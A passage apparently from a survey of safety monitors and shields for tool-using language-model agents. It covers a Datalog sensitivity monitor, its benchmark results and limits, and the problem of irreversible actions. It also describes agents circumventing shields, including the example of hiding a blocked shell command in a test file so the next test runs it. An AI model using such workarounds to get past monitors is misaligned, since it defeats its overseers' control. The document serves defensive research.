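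The policy is a set of logical rules written in Datalog. For each tool, a rule defines how sensitivity spreads: a copy is sensitive if the original is, and a merged file is sensitive if either part is. Finding the exact worst case requires assigning a probability to every combination of true and false facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each added fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore keep only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts, and require these numbers to form a *positive semidefinite* matrix. Every probability distribution meets this condition, so the maximum under it can't be below the true worst case, but it can be above it because some matrices that meet the condition don't correspond to any distribution.

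They tested the monitor on 197 sequences of shell commands from the Intercode benchmark, each with an added step that shares data, and on 377 agent runs from ATBench. With a limit of 20%, the results on Intercode were:

| Method | Unsafe actions blocked | Share of blocks that were justified |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 100% | 100% |
| Praline, an earlier worst-case solver | 100% | 97.9% |
| Simulation that assumes independence | 60.0% | 100% |
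| Detector outputs turned into yes or no | 71.6% | 98.6% |

On ATBench, the simulation blocked 88% of unsafe actions and the yes-or-no method blocked 84%. The new method took 0.2 seconds per check on Intercode and 0.3 on ATBench, compared with 1.0 and 7.2 for Praline. On six harder problems about leaks in cryptographic software, it was slower, taking 1.9 seconds compared with Praline's 0.3.

These figures measure how closely the method approximates the exact worst case, not how many real leaks it would prevent. An action counted as unsafe if its exact worst-case probability was over the limit. The researchers generated the detectors' error rates at random and left out tasks with more than 12 facts and rules, for which the exact calculation takes too long.

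Because the monitor doesn't predict the agent's next actions, it needs no Markov property, and the monitor remains valid if the language model is replaced. For the same reason, it can't detect that a harmless step is leading toward a dangerous one. Its bound holds only if each tool's error rate has been measured on representative data and attackers can't make the tools fail more often. The bound also weakens over long runs. If an agent merges 20 files, each with a 5% chance of being sensitive, the chance that at least one is sensitive could be as high as 100%, compared with 64% if the files were independent. Information about how errors are correlated can lower the worst case, but the developer has to supply it.

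### Shields for tool-using language models

An agent on a grid has only four actions, but a shell accepts any command, so a shield can't list all the safe ones in advance and has to check each command after the language model writes it. A learned MDP can supply only the average risk of the command's category, which may be far too low for a destructive command. Solko-Breslin and colleagues face a similar problem with their rules, because agents often write new scripts whose effects nobody has described, and an attacker could exploit a vague rule to disguise a harmful action as a permitted one.

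Agents can also get around a shield without an attacker. Dantas and colleagues describe an experiment with agents that carry out transactions for customers. Even when 94% of unsafe actions were blocked, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low, since it comes from a single study. A learned MDP is poorly suited to predicting these workarounds. If a shield blocks the shell, the coding agent might use the edit tool to put the same command into a test file, and the next test would run it. The model would still assign the edit tool a risk of 1%, because no agent in the traces had a reason to do this.

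Irreversible actions make it hard to learn a shield from experience. Tappler's agents fell into pits thousands of times and started again, but an agent can't start again after deleting a customer database. A developer can collect the violations in a sandbox, but the learned MDP then describes the sandbox, where a command may have different consequences than on a live system.

Finally, when a shield blocks an action, the agent needs something safe to do instead. Solko-Breslin and colleagues' monitor returns an explanation so that the agent can try something else. They suggest asking the user when a calculation is too large to finish in time, but warn that people who receive too many requests may start approving them without thought. Stopping the run is often safe for a coding agent, but it can be dangerous if a robot has left the stove on or an agent is halfway through moving a database. A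 developer could add "ask the user", "undo" and "stop" to the MDP as actions with risks of their own. Agents seldom take these actions unprompted, so estimating their risks would require new runs in which the agent has to use them.
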